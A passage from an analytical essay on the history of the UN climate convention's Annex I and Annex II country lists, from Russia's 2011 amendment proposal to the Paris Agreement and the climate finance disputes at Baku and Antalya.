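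The journal article concludes from such cases that the old system was less rigid than its reputation suggests, because governments that could not easily change the lists found flexibility elsewhere. That is true, but the flexibility mostly helped countries that already had heavy duties and wanted relief, and did nothing to extend those duties to South Korea or Saudi Arabia.

Türkiye has never stopped asking to leave Annex I. It complains that the classification limits its access to climate finance and raises expectations about its emission cuts and reporting. In 2025, while competing with Australia to host the next year's conference, Türkiye indicated that it might withdraw its bid, according to unnamed sources in *SB62* (Barbiroglio, Gualandi and Szabo, 2025). *COP30* (Carbon Pulse, 2025), also citing unnamed sources, reports that Türkiye was at one point willing to withdraw in return for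 removal from Annex I, and that Australia was understood to be offering diplomatic support for the removal. But removal would probably have needed consensus among all the parties, and Australia could offer only its own support. Türkiye won the right to host and held the conference in Antalya in November 2026 while still in Annex I.

### Russia's proposal for regular reviews

Russia made the most direct attempt to repair the lists. In May 2011 it asked the other parties to add one sentence to Article 4.2(f). UNFCCC's *Proposal from the Russian Federation to amend article 4, paragraph 2 (f)* (2011) gives the full text, which provides for further reviews of the two annexes "on a periodic basis", at intervals chosen by the conference, until the convention achieved its objective. Russia argued that the lists should reflect how economies had developed since 1992, and that updating them regularly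 would be the fairest way to share the burden.

Russia's proposed sentence would have followed the words "with the approval of the Party concerned", which Russia left in place. A review could have found that Qatar was richer than nearly every country in Annex I, and Qatar could still have declined to join. At most, the proposal would have made governments discuss the question regularly and in public, which might have embarrassed a few of them but would not have given any unwilling country new duties.

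The proposal also had to go through the slow procedure it was meant to improve. Because it would have changed the treaty's main text, three-fourths of all parties had to accept it.

Governments discussed Russia's proposal to amend Article 4.2(f) at the Durban conference in December 2011. Other developed countries supported it, according to *Deep divide over Russian proposal to amend UNFCCC Article 4.2(f)* (Chee, 2011). The United States praised Russia for raising the subject but saw no agreement yet. India thought it was the wrong time. China noted that some parties considered the amendment unnecessary because the annexes were already evolving case by case. Russia replied that a case-by-case approach was not enough.

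At the end of the fourth meeting, Russia declared that the possibilities for consensus had run out and asked for a vote by three-fourths majority. India asked who had the authority to decide that. China denied that all efforts were exhausted, calling the talks "a very initial discussion". Zimbabwe worried about the precedent. Most parties wanted to postpone the matter until the next conference, and the vote never took place.

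The arguments changed little afterwards. Raman and Zhu report that at Warsaw in 2013, the United States wanted some countries to be able to "graduate" into Annex I. China called a review of the annexes "very dangerous" because it would erode the convention's foundation. Russia said it was surprised by this. Singapore said no new procedure was needed, because the treaty already had one for amending the annexes. Singapore was right about the law, but the existing procedure depended on the consent of countries like Singapore.

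At Lima in 2014, according to Chiew and Chee, Canada considered the division between Annex I and the rest outdated, and Australia agreed. China opposed any amendment, arguing that the convention was the result of a balanced negotiation. It also thought that the parties had exhausted the discussion, though in 2011 it had denied that they had exhausted their efforts at consensus. These positions are compatible, because China was arguing against a vote in 2011 and for dropping the subject in 2014, but both would have left the lists unchanged.

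By 2016 Russia had stopped pressing its proposal. Zhu's *Proposals on decision-making process and UNFCCC amendments referred to COP 23* (2016) reports that Russia suggested holding the item "in abeyance", which would keep it on the agenda without discussion. Under the draft rules of procedure, unfinished business passes automatically to the next conference unless the parties decide otherwise. UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2025), for the conference in Belém, Brazil, lists the proposal as held in abeyance. Governments suspended it again at Antalya in 2026, after fifteen years without progress, according to Exame's *COP31 começa sem disputa de agenda, mas adia debates sobre financiamento climático* (2026).

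### Which countries a consent rule selects

Under a consent rule, a country changes category only if it agrees. A government that cares mainly about national costs and benefits will agree to heavier duties only when its country's gains from moving exceed the new costs, however much other countries would benefit. A small example with invented figures shows which countries will volunteer.

Suppose three countries are considering whether to join the category with heavier duties. Joining would require a country to bring its emissions 10% below some earlier level. Each tonne costs $20 to cut, and each tonne emitted does $50 of damage around the world.

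The first country is small and about to enter the EU, which will require the same emissions cuts anyway. Joining the list costs it $1 million a year in extra reporting and brings $5 million in benefits from easier cooperation with its neighbours, so it joins, but world emissions do not change.

The second country emitted 300 million tonnes in 1990 and now, after an industrial collapse, emits 150 million. A target 10% below the 1990 level lets it emit 270 million tonnes, so it has 120 million tonnes of allowances to spare. At $10 a tonne, they are worth $1.2 billion a year, so the country is very keen to join. But if it sells them all, the buyers can emit up to 120 million tonnes more, and the world may be worse off.

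The third country is large and growing, and emits 5 billion tonnes. Joining would mean cutting 10%, or 500 million tonnes, which at $20 a tonne would cost $10 billion a year. The country would also lose $1 billion in climate money from richer countries. The cut would prevent $25 billion of damage worldwide, but only $2.5 billion of that in the country itself. Counting only its own costs and benefits, it would lose $8.5 billion, so it stays out, even though it is the only one of the three whose joining would reduce emissions.

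| Invented country | Own gain per year | Own cost per year | Wants to join? | Effect on world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small EU candidate | $5 million | $1 million | Yes | None |
| Shrunken industrial economy | $1.2 billion | Close to zero | Yes | May rise by up to 120 million tonnes |
| Large growing economy | $2.5 billion | $11 billion | No | Would fall by 500 million tonnes |

Malta and Cyprus resemble the first country, and Kazakhstan in 1999 resembled the second. The example leaves out reputation, fairness and domestic politics, which all matter to governments. It also treats the country's own consent as sufficient. In the climate convention the other parties had to agree too, and they would have had good reason to refuse the second country. They could block a country whose joining would do harm, but they could not add a large country without its consent, even if all of them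 wanted it on the list.

Even under a consent rule, the large country could agree to a cut if someone changed its incentives. The rest of the world would gain $22.5 billion a year from the cut, and the country needs only $8.5 billion to break even, so a payment of $12 billion would leave both sides better off. Such a payment is hard to arrange, because each of the other countries would like someone else to pay and the large country has an incentive to exaggerate its costs. The 1992 convention instead discouraged countries from joining Annex I, since joining meant giving up climate money.

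## Why many governments wanted the lists kept

South Korea had obvious reasons to stay out of Annex I. Much poorer governments had few emissions to cut, so it is harder to see why they so often helped defend a boundary that sheltered richer ones. Money and freedom from targets partly explain this, but many governments also thought the lists were fair, and their case was stronger than critics usually admit.

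### What countries outside Annex I stood to lose

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country outside Annex I could let its emissions grow without limit. This freedom mattered a great deal to China and India, which were building power stations quickly, and very little to a small island state. If it had been the only motive for keeping the lists, the smallest emitters would have been happy to see the biggest ones lose it, and by 2014 many of them were. Ott, Obergassel and colleagues (2014) report in *Climate policy* that at that year's Lima conference the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) stressed the importance of mandatory contributions to emission cuts from all major emitters. The least developed countries agreed with the industrialised ones that emission cuts should be central to every country's pledge.

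Oil exporters had a different reason to resist. A successful target in any country would reduce demand for oil, so Saudi Arabia stood to lose even from targets that applied only to Europe. It therefore benefited from a long dispute about the lists, regardless of who won.

Climate money also mattered, though mostly to poorer countries. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, give the example of Argentina, which might have put its development aid at risk by joining Annex I. Singapore and Qatar had no such aid to lose, but they had reason to worry about being asked to pay, since industrialised countries at Lima wanted every country "in a position to do so" to help fund poorer ones. But money does not explain why a poor country would object when a richer one moved to Annex I, since that would, if anything, leave fewer countries competing for the same funds.

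Fear of precedent better explains why many governments wanted the lists kept. When Argentina offered to take on a target in 1998, other developing countries fiercely opposed the offer because they expected to be pressed to do the same, according to *The politicization of the climate* (Castro and Kammerer, 2017). A year later, Annex I countries welcomed Kazakhstan's request to join them, but several developing countries were sceptical. Kazakhstan resembled them much more than the European states that had joined earlier did. Croatia, Monaco and Malta all joined, but this set no precedent for Brazil or Indonesia. Worries about Kazakhstan's surplus allowances also played a part, but they cannot explain the hostility to Argentina's offer.

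The lack of criteria made precedents more threatening. If the treaty had required countries to join Annex I once their income reached $15,000 per head, Argentina, at roughly $8,000 in 1998, would clearly have been volunteering, and a country with a similar income could have cited the threshold and declined to join. Without a threshold, Argentina's move would have become the best available evidence of which countries were expected to join.

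### Whether the lists created their own defenders

*Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) proposes the "constructed peer group" hypothesis, that a treaty can create a coalition by sorting countries into groups. Members of an exempt group share an interest in keeping the exemption, even if they have little else in common, while countries without it share an interest in ending it. Delegates from the same group also meet often and come to trust one another. If each group settles its position before meeting the other, the two sides have less room to compromise.

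By 2009 the labels had caught on. An Indian activist at that year's talks in Bangkok wrote an article on why she shouldn't date "an Annex I guy", complaining that he would not commit and refused to finance dinners.

The hypothesis is hard to test because rich countries tend to agree with one another anyway. The researchers used the overlap in income between the two groups. In 2007, income per head ranged from about $6,800 in Ukraine to $107,500 in Liechtenstein within Annex I, and from $280 in Liberia to $78,900 in Qatar outside it. If the list itself influenced behaviour, similar countries inside and outside Annex I should have behaved differently.

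Castro and colleagues used published summaries of about 90 days of negotiations between December 2007 and December 2009 to count how often each of 173 participants spoke in support of nine prominent countries and coalitions. They then estimated the effect of being in Annex I, controlling for income, emissions, population, vulnerability to climate change, political freedom and other characteristics. As a second test, they matched each Annex I country with the five countries outside Annex I most similar to it.

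The table gives the results as percentages of the supported party's statements. The averages are low because most delegations ignore most of what others say. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Party supported | Average support | Effect of being in Annex I, with controls | Effect of being in Annex I, matched countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.45 | +0.65 | +1.6* |
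| United States | 0.42 | +0.36* | +1.3* |
| Russia | 0.55 | +3.97 | +5.4 |
| AOSIS | 0.53 | −0.22 | −0.9* |
| African Group | 0.60 | −0.32 | −1.2 |
| Tuvalu | 0.44 | −0.21 | −1.0 |
| China | 0.95 | −0.54 | −1.4* |
| India | 0.70 | −0.50 | −2.9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.63 | −0.18* | −1.8 |

Every estimate is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Annex I countries supported the three parties inside Annex I more, and the six outside it less, than their other characteristics would predict. The sizes of these effects are less certain. Only 20 of the 155 participants in the Russian estimate ever supported Russia, so a few old allies may account for much of that large estimate. The matched comparison used about 39 participants, only seven or eight of them in Annex I. The researchers also had records only of open meetings, and governments settle many of the hardest questions in private. They conclude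 that the division had real but not disastrous consequences for the negotiations.

The 2021 study by Castro and Kammerer is more convincing because it covers 62,097 interactions from 1995 to 2013. Its coders recorded whether one party supported or opposed another, and on what subject. In November 1999, for example, the EU suggested that more countries might limit their emissions after Kyoto's first period, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. The coders recorded China and India as opposing the EU and agreeing with each other. The analysis controlled for the countries' characteristics, trade and aid, and for how they had treated one another in earlier talks.

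Two countries in the same group were 7% to 27% more likely to cooperate than two from different groups, depending on the group and the subject. The effect was generally larger outside Annex I, even though those countries had less in common. It was strongest when the subject was emission cuts. In the study's fullest model, the odds that an exchange between two countries outside Annex I would be cooperative were about three times as high on emission cuts as on other subjects. Tripling the odds raises an 80% chance to 92%. For countries on opposite sides of the division, the odds fell by about 40%.

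These results fit a shared interest in avoiding emissions targets better than a growing sense of common identity. If delegates had increasingly identified with their group, the effect of group membership should have strengthened over time, but it did not. Annex I countries showed no similar unity on emission cuts, because the EU wanted binding targets while a group led by the United States wanted to abolish them or extend them to large developing countries.

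However, the G77 has existed since 1964, and its members are almost the same countries as those outside Annex I, so the lists may have strengthened an old alliance more than they created a new one. When the researchers controlled for G77 membership, the effect became weaker but did not disappear. Nobody can observe how the same governments would have negotiated without the lists. But the exemption explains why G77 members were most united on emission cuts, which their long-standing alliance does not explain by itself.

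### The fairness case

Governments that wanted an exemption could also believe they deserved it. In 1992 developing countries accepted a treaty with duties for everyone, on the understanding that richer countries would act first and help pay. To them, changing the lists meant reopening that deal and keeping only the parts that suited richer countries. During the four years of talks before Paris, they insisted that a new agreement must not "rewrite, replace or reinterpret the Convention", according to Social Watch's *The climate change battle in Paris*.

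The deal also reflected who had caused the problem. By 1992 Annex I countries had produced most of the carbon dioxide people had ever released. They had become rich on cheap coal and oil, and now wanted limits on the same fuels in countries where many homes had no electricity. Having already emitted so much, they could not fairly insist that every country accept the same limits from then on.

The richer countries also failed to keep many of their promises. American emissions rose by about 14% during the 1990s, although the United States had accepted the aim of returning to 1990 levels. Canada promised at Kyoto to cut its emissions by 6%, but they were well above the 1990 level when it withdrew from the protocol in 2011. Ott and colleagues found at the end of 2014 that no developed country had strengthened its 2010 pledge to cut emissions by 2020, and that Japan had weakened its own. Developed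 countries had promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they reached that sum two years late.

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period met their targets, although nine of them needed to buy allowances or credits. But the records of the United States and Canada gave developing countries good reason to ask why they should be next to take on targets.

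The usual reply is that current emissions cause warming regardless of what governments promised in 1992. Even if every Annex I country stopped emitting, most of the world's emissions would continue. China's past poverty does not reduce the warming from a Chinese coal plant. On this view, the treaty cannot meet its objective while it exempts most of the world's emissions, and poor countries would suffer most from the failure.

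This argument is right about where emissions must fall, but it does not settle who should pay for the cuts. If India can avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for $20 and Germany for $60, it makes sense to start in India, but Germany could still pay the $20. The convention's promise to cover incremental costs rested on this distinction. Defenders of the lists could therefore accept that emissions had to fall in developing countries without accepting that those countries had a duty to pay.

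Their answer only helps the climate if richer countries pay, and those countries were never likely to pay for most of China's cuts as China became a major economic rival. It also fails for Qatar, which could easily pay for its own. The fairness case therefore seems strong for India and most of Africa, reasonable for China in the 1990s but weaker since, and poor for the Gulf states. But a list with only two groups gave all of them the same exemption, and a government that feared losing its own had reason to defend everyone else's.

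A survey of people involved in the negotiations suggests that some criteria would have divided them less than others. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, contacted 5,840 people, mostly delegates to the 2010 and 2011 conferences, and analysed 329 replies from 112 countries. Each respondent divided 100 percentage points among several rules for sharing emission cuts. Opinions on a rule based on current emissions still followed the old division, and emerging economies also differed from other developing countries. Views on ability to pay were closer together. The response rate was low and the answers were not binding, but critics of the lists who relied on current emissions were using a more divisive argument than ability to pay.

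### From Berlin to the American refusal

The lists became more fixed in the two years before Kyoto. In the Berlin Mandate of 1995, governments agreed that the convention's existing duties were inadequate, but confined new commitments to Annex I countries. Starting with those countries was sensible for one round of talks, since the convention already expected developed countries to lead. But the mandate set no date or income level at which other countries should take on commitments. Developing countries could therefore treat the exemption as lasting, and American politicians could tell voters that it would never end.

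In July 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd–Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any protocol that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, though these did not have to be equally strict. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but ratifying a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so President Clinton could not ignore it.

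The Senate wanted developing countries to make commitments before the United States ratified anything, and developing countries wanted the United States to act first. At Kyoto in December 1997, New Zealand proposed, with American support, that developing countries take on limits in a later period. China and most of the G77 refused. They also objected to the draft article on voluntary commitments, fearing that these would soon become mandatory, and the Argentine chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, dropped it on the last night. The article would have let countries like Argentina take on commitments, but it would not have satisfied the Senate, which wanted them to be mandatory for developing countries.

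The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy.

The exemption was a real obstacle to ratification. Even senators who favoured climate action, such as John Kerry, voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, and it is hard to see 67 senators approving a treaty that clearly failed the resolution's main test. But the EU and Japan faced the same exemption for China and ratified anyway. The American target was also very demanding by 2001, because reaching the agreed 7% below 1990 levels meant cutting current emissions by nearly a fifth in about a decade.

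American decisions at home suggest that the cost of cutting emissions would have been enough to stop ratification. In the letter rejecting Kyoto, Bush also abandoned a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from American power plants, which he could have kept whatever China did. In 2003 only 43 senators voted for a domestic bill to return most emissions to their 2000 level by 2010, a much milder target than Kyoto's. President Trump twice took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which requires pledges from China and India too. The split between the lists probably made ratification impossible, and it gave politicians who disliked the cost a more respectable reason to refuse, but the United States would probably not have ratified even without the split.

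The US refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol left the largest emitter of the time without a binding target and gave other governments an excuse to abandon theirs. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined targets for the second Kyoto period, from 2013 to 2020. All three cited the major emitters that had no targets. The countries that accepted targets for that period produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. In 1997, however, developing countries would probably have blocked any protocol that ended their exemption, so the exemption may have been necessary to get a protocol at all.

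### A debate that stopped moving

By the mid-2000s, the argument about new commitments was barely developing. In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) calls this "ossification", a condition in which negotiators no longer take in new information, exchange ideas freely or build trust. She gives several causes, including the entrenched North–South divide, the consensus rules, deliberate obstruction, the United States' absence from Kyoto and weak action at home.

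Depledge's shorter article from the same year, *Averting Ossification in MEAs* (2006), describes the symptoms (MEAs are multilateral environmental agreements). Delegates repeated old text because they could not agree on anything new, and commitments for developing countries had become "almost a taboo topic". She blames obstruction mainly on a small group of oil-exporting developing countries. She also wonders whether officials who had spent years in the talks had come to see more talks as an acceptable result.

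Depledge's account fits the debates over amending the lists, in which governments made much the same arguments in 2014 as in 2011. But it does not show how much of the paralysis the lists themselves caused. She found similar stagnation in the talks on forests and whaling, where governments disagreed about the basic purpose of the agreement. Even in the climate talks, negotiators could make progress if they reframed an issue slightly. Before Kyoto, "joint implementation", in which one country pays for emission cuts in another, was too controversial to discuss. Informal exchanges then produced the Clean Development Mechanism, which developing countries accepted although it did essentially the same thing under a new name.

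The Paris Agreement ended the old exemption by requiring a pledge from every country, which made it possible to test how attached governments were to the lists. Castro (2020), in *Past and future of burden sharing in the climate regime*, compared the written positions of two coalitions of developing countries before and after Paris. A progressive group of Latin American countries wanted agreements to cover more of the world's emitters, while the Like-Minded Developing Countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, wanted to preserve the old division. Both coalitions consist of countries outside Annex I, so that status cannot by itself explain why a government defends the lists. Castro also examined whether governments that wanted to abolish the division proposed more ambitious climate policies themselves. A year later, Castro and Kammerer observed that the division was still evident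 in the negotiations. Under Paris, developed countries also kept the main duty to pay.

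## What the Paris Agreement put in place of the lists

Annex I and Annex II are still in the climate convention, but governments bypassed them by negotiating a separate agreement that never mentions them. This took six years, from the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 to the Paris conference of December 2015. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own emissions target, and all report under common rules. "Developed" countries must still pay for climate action in "developing" ones, but the agreement defines neither word.

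### From Copenhagen to Lima

Governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first period, but produced only a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled much of it among themselves on the last evening. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected, so the conference merely "took note" of it.

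The accord had no legal force, but it asked countries on both sides of the old division to write down what they would do by 2020. Annex I countries entered emissions targets in one appendix, and developing countries entered "mitigation actions" in another. The separate appendices preserved the lists, but governments now picked their own numbers, and China, India, Brazil and South Korea offered numbers for the first time. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level. China offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40% to 45% over the same period, which left plenty of room for its total emissions to grow. If an economy triples in size while its emissions per unit of output fall by 45%, its total emissions still rise by 65%.

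At the 2011 Durban conference, where Russia asked in vain for a vote on amending the annexes, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". Unlike the Berlin Mandate of 1995, the Durban mandate did not exempt developing countries from new commitments. It also did not mention CBDR, an omission Rajamani traces to a dispute over wording. Developed countries wanted to signal that the principle must reflect present economic realities, and developing countries refused. But governments did specify that the new agreement would be "under the Convention", which indirectly brought back the convention's principles.

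Decisions at the next two conferences, in Doha and Warsaw, referred to the convention's principles in general without naming this one. At Warsaw, negotiators also introduced the term "nationally determined contributions" for what each country would offer. They chose "contributions" because "commitments" would have suggested the duties of Annex I countries, and "actions" those of developing countries.

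The United States and China found the wording that brought CBDR back. In November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' next climate targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26% to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Their statement qualified CBDR with a reference to different national circumstances, and a month later the Lima conference adopted the same qualification for all countries. The joint announcement also weakened the old American complaint that China was doing nothing.

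The phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" was useful because the United States could claim that duties would now change as countries changed, while China and India could still say that the phrase made little difference. Governments included it in the Paris Agreement a year later.

### A different arrangement for each duty

Negotiators had good reason not to look for one general rule of fairness. Håkon Sælen and Vegard Tørstad counted the fairness arguments in governments' documents from three years of talks before Paris, and describe the results for Climate Strategies, a research network. Australia, Canada, Russia and the United States appealed to capability in more than 75% of their references to fairness. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia mostly appealed to responsibility for causing the problem. Across more than 160 parties, being in Annex I predicted a government's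 view of fairness better than its historical emissions or its ability to pay did. Whether or not the list formed those views, a debate about principles would probably have turned into another debate about the lists.

The Paris Agreement instead divides each duty in its own way.

| Duty | Who has it | Who decides what a country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions target | Every party | The country itself |
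| Reporting | Every party, with flexibility for developing countries that need it | Common rules, but a developing country decides whether it needs flexibility |
| Climate finance | "Developed" countries must pay, and others may volunteer | No formula; each developed country decides how much to give |

Every party must submit a new emissions target every five years. Each target should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Governments choose their own targets, so their duties differ, an arrangement known as self-differentiation. Each government must explain why its target is fair and ambitious, and Rajamani finds that they tend to pick indicators that suit their own case.

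China is still outside Annex I, but the type of target it sets has changed since Copenhagen. Its 2009 pledge limited only emissions per unit of output. The next one added a date for emissions to peak, and in September 2025 Xi announced the first absolute cut, of 7% to 10% below the peak by 2035. Many analysts thought China could do far more, and cheap solar power and electric cars probably contributed more to the change than any treaty. Still, China would hardly have accepted an absolute target if that had meant joining Annex I.

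The Paris Agreement has one set of reporting rules, with flexibility for developing countries "that need it in the light of their capacities". Governments worked out the details at Katowice, Poland, in 2018. For example, a developing country that cannot measure all seven listed greenhouse gases may report on only three. It must name the rule it is not fully following, describe what it lacks, and estimate when it will be able to comply. The experts who review its report may not question whether it needs the flexibility.

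A government could abuse this, but the design suits a growing country much better than the 1992 categories did. The leniency covers a specific weakness instead of following from the country's status, and the country has to estimate when it will stop needing it. Participation has been slow but broad. The first reports were due by the end of 2024, and governments had submitted 140 of them by 17 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the Antalya conference.

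The Paris Agreement has no list of developed countries, so governments can describe themselves as developed or developing. When Türkiye ratified the agreement in 2021, it declared that it would implement it as a developing country. The declaration needed nobody else's consent, unlike leaving Annex I, but it gave Türkiye no claim on climate funds.

### What universal coverage cost

Governments gave up the legal duty to meet a target in order to get one from every country. Under Article 4.2, a party must prepare, communicate and maintain a target that it "intends to achieve", and must take domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. A government that makes a serious effort and still misses its target has not broken the agreement. A committee of experts oversees compliance, but it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Kyoto was stricter on paper. A country that exceeded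 its limit was in breach, and was supposed to make up the excess plus another 30% of it in the next period.

American law was one reason for the weaker duty. On the last day in Paris, the final text stated that developed countries "shall" lead with absolute emissions targets, where negotiators had expected "should". American lawyers feared that "shall" would create a legal obligation requiring Senate approval, which the Senate had no intention of giving. After hurried talks, a UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later. Obama could then join on his own authority.

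Governments may have lost less than it seems by giving up Kyoto's binding targets. Those targets did not stop Canada from leaving, and by the second commitment period they covered only a small share of the world's emissions. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their latest targets, according to the draft Antalya decision. A weak duty could well achieve more than a strict one if it applies to nearly everyone instead of a few.

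The same draft credits the world with real progress. Some projections before Paris put warming at more than 4°C, and full implementation of current national plans would bring this down to around 2.6°C, which is still far above the agreed limit of "well below" 2°C. However, the pre-Paris figure comes from the pessimistic end of the range, clean energy would have become cheaper anyway, and the agreement does not require full implementation. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement is due to Paris.

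Self-chosen targets also share a weakness with the old treaty's consent rule. A government that mainly weighs its own costs and benefits will pick a target close to what it would have done without one. Every five years the parties review their progress towards the temperature goal in a global stocktake, but Rajamani points out that they may assess only collective progress. They can conclude that the targets are too low in total, but not that Saudi Arabia's or Australia's is too low.

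### The line that survived in finance

Governments did not apply self-differentiation to the duty to pay. Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide money to developing ones, "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". Those obligations fall on the Annex II countries, so the agreement implicitly keeps the 1992 list of payers. Article 9.2 encourages other parties to give voluntarily. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have done so without accepting a duty to give again. South Korea contributes to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects, and the United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million in 2023 to a fund for countries damaged by climate disasters.

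In 2024, governments had to replace the old goal of $100 billion a year, and a major dispute arose over the contributor base, the set of countries that should pay. Switzerland proposed two tests for who should contribute. One covered any of the ten largest emitters of carbon dioxide whose national income was above $22,000 per head, adjusted for local prices. The other covered countries with cumulative emissions of at least 250 tonnes per person and an income above $40,000 per head. Canada also proposed criteria based on emissions and income.

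South Korea and Saudi Arabia would easily have passed the cumulative emissions test. China had emitted too little per person to pass it, but it is the largest emitter, and its income was close to the $22,000 threshold in the other test. India is also among the ten largest emitters, but it is much too poor to have qualified.

These tests would have created indexed categories, which countries enter as their emissions and incomes grow. At least in design, they are a clear improvement on a fixed list. But Switzerland very likely checked which countries would meet the thresholds before choosing them. Developing countries rejected any new criteria, arguing that Paris had already settled who must pay.

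At Baku in November 2024, governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", as Dialogue Earth reports. They adopted no criteria for contributors and did not specify what share developed countries must provide. The decision encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and says that doing so does not affect their status. This removed one of the main risks of volunteering, which was that other governments would treat a contribution as an admission that the contributor was no longer a developing country.

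The Baku decision also lets governments count all climate finance from multilateral development banks towards the goal. China and other developing countries own shares in these banks, so some of their money counts without anyone having to call them contributors.

Developed countries provided and mobilised $136.7 billion in 2024 by the OECD's count, according to Business Standard. The Baku goal is more than twice that, but the two totals are not strictly comparable because the OECD counts only the part of the banks' finance that it attributes to developed countries.

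Another $1 trillion a year is supposed to come from a much wider range of sources. Governments at Baku set a looser target of $1.3 trillion a year in total by 2035, including private investment. A later plan by the Azerbaijani and Brazilian hosts of the talks attributed only $40 billion of that total to cooperation between developing countries.

China's own contributions are modest by comparison. The Chinese government puts them at 177 billion yuan (about $25 billion) since 2016, according to Dialogue Earth, but has not said how much was grants, loans or private investment. E3G, a think tank, estimates that Chinese government bodies and state policy banks provided about $3 billion a year between 2015 and 2021, roughly 2% of the OECD's figure for developed countries in 2024. Chinese companies have committed far more, at least $227 billion since 2011, to factories abroad that make batteries,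 solar panels and similar goods. But they are mainly seeking profit, and no official body seems to track the total.

China insists that its financial contributions are voluntary and separate from what developed countries owe. Ma Jun, who heads a Chinese environmental institute, made the same distinction to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, during the Antalya conference. China objects more to the obligation than to the expense. If it accepted an obligation, it could expect other governments to ask for larger sums every few years, and it would lose its best argument for remaining grouped with developing countries on other issues.

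### Belém and Antalya

In 2025 Bolivia proposed a programme of talks on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, according to Asianet Newsable. Developing countries wanted it to deal only with Article 9.1, which covers what developed countries owe. Down To Earth's *Bonn climate conference 2026 what happened on climate finance in week one* (2026) explains that developed countries refused, and that the two sides compromised at the Belém conference that November on a programme about Article 9 more broadly. The official mandate, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Work Programme on Climate Finance*, covers Article 9.1 "in the context of Article 9 of the Paris Agreement as a whole". The programme therefore also includes Article 9.2, which covers voluntary contributors.

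Developed countries used the wider mandate to raise expanding the donor base at the mid-year talks in Bonn in June 2026, according to Third World Network. They also saw no need to put the programme on the formal agenda for Antalya, and the argument over that continued into the conference's opening day. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, had already called demands for new finance commitments "dead in the water".

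Raman (2026) reports in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1* that the G77 and China wanted to discuss in Antalya how the countries in Annex II should share the financial burden among themselves. Developing countries were still citing that list by name more than three decades after governments drew it up. Palmuu (2026) reports in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* that Switzerland instead proposed a separate strand of work on broadening the contributor base, which would mean looking beyond the list.

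Neither got its way. A draft of 14 November contained wording on broadening the contributor base, according to Asianet Newsable. Five days later the conference president put forward a new text, UNFCCC's *Work programme on climate finance* (2026), which contained nothing on contributors. The final decision seems to contain nothing on them either. Palmuu goes through most of its paragraphs and reports no such wording. Nor does Libnanews' shorter account, *COP31*, which adds that the decision provides no new money.

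The decision continues the talks through 2027 and 2028. Palmuu, who writes for Third World Network, considers this a big win for developing countries because their opponents had not wanted any decision. But the talks will still cover all of Article 9, so developed countries can raise the contributor base again next year.

The conference's main political text, the "Antalya Pact", would have dealt with the question more directly. Its last draft recalled developed countries' duty to provide money and noted that others may contribute voluntarily, according to RTVE's *La cumbre del clima estudia un nuevo borrador* (2026). This only restated what Paris already provides. The dispute over fossil fuels kept governments from adopting the pact, so it has no standing, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) notes.

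Governments split differently over fossil fuels than over finance. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact together, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the Marshall Islands and Panama were among the objectors. This alliance across the old division was fairly small. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries would have accepted the text. But the G77 hardly split over finance. Palmuu describes a joint proposal by the Arab, African and Like-Minded groups and the progressive Latin American group, supported by China and the small islands. Since Paris, a government can favour strict action on emissions without weakening its claim to climate finance, and several poorer countries now call for both.

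### The Court's opinion and its limits

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" (paragraph 226 of its opinion). The court thereby adopted the reading of the Lima phrase that developed countries preferred. Under that reading, Qatar cannot claim to be a developing country merely because it was outside Annex I in 1992.

Developing countries also gained, because the Court treated past emissions as a reason for heavier duties, although this reasoning appears nowhere in the climate treaties. Rajamani found only one reference to "historical responsibility" in all of governments' decisions under these treaties, in a text from Cancún in 2010. The Mexican hosts had written that text and presented it in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

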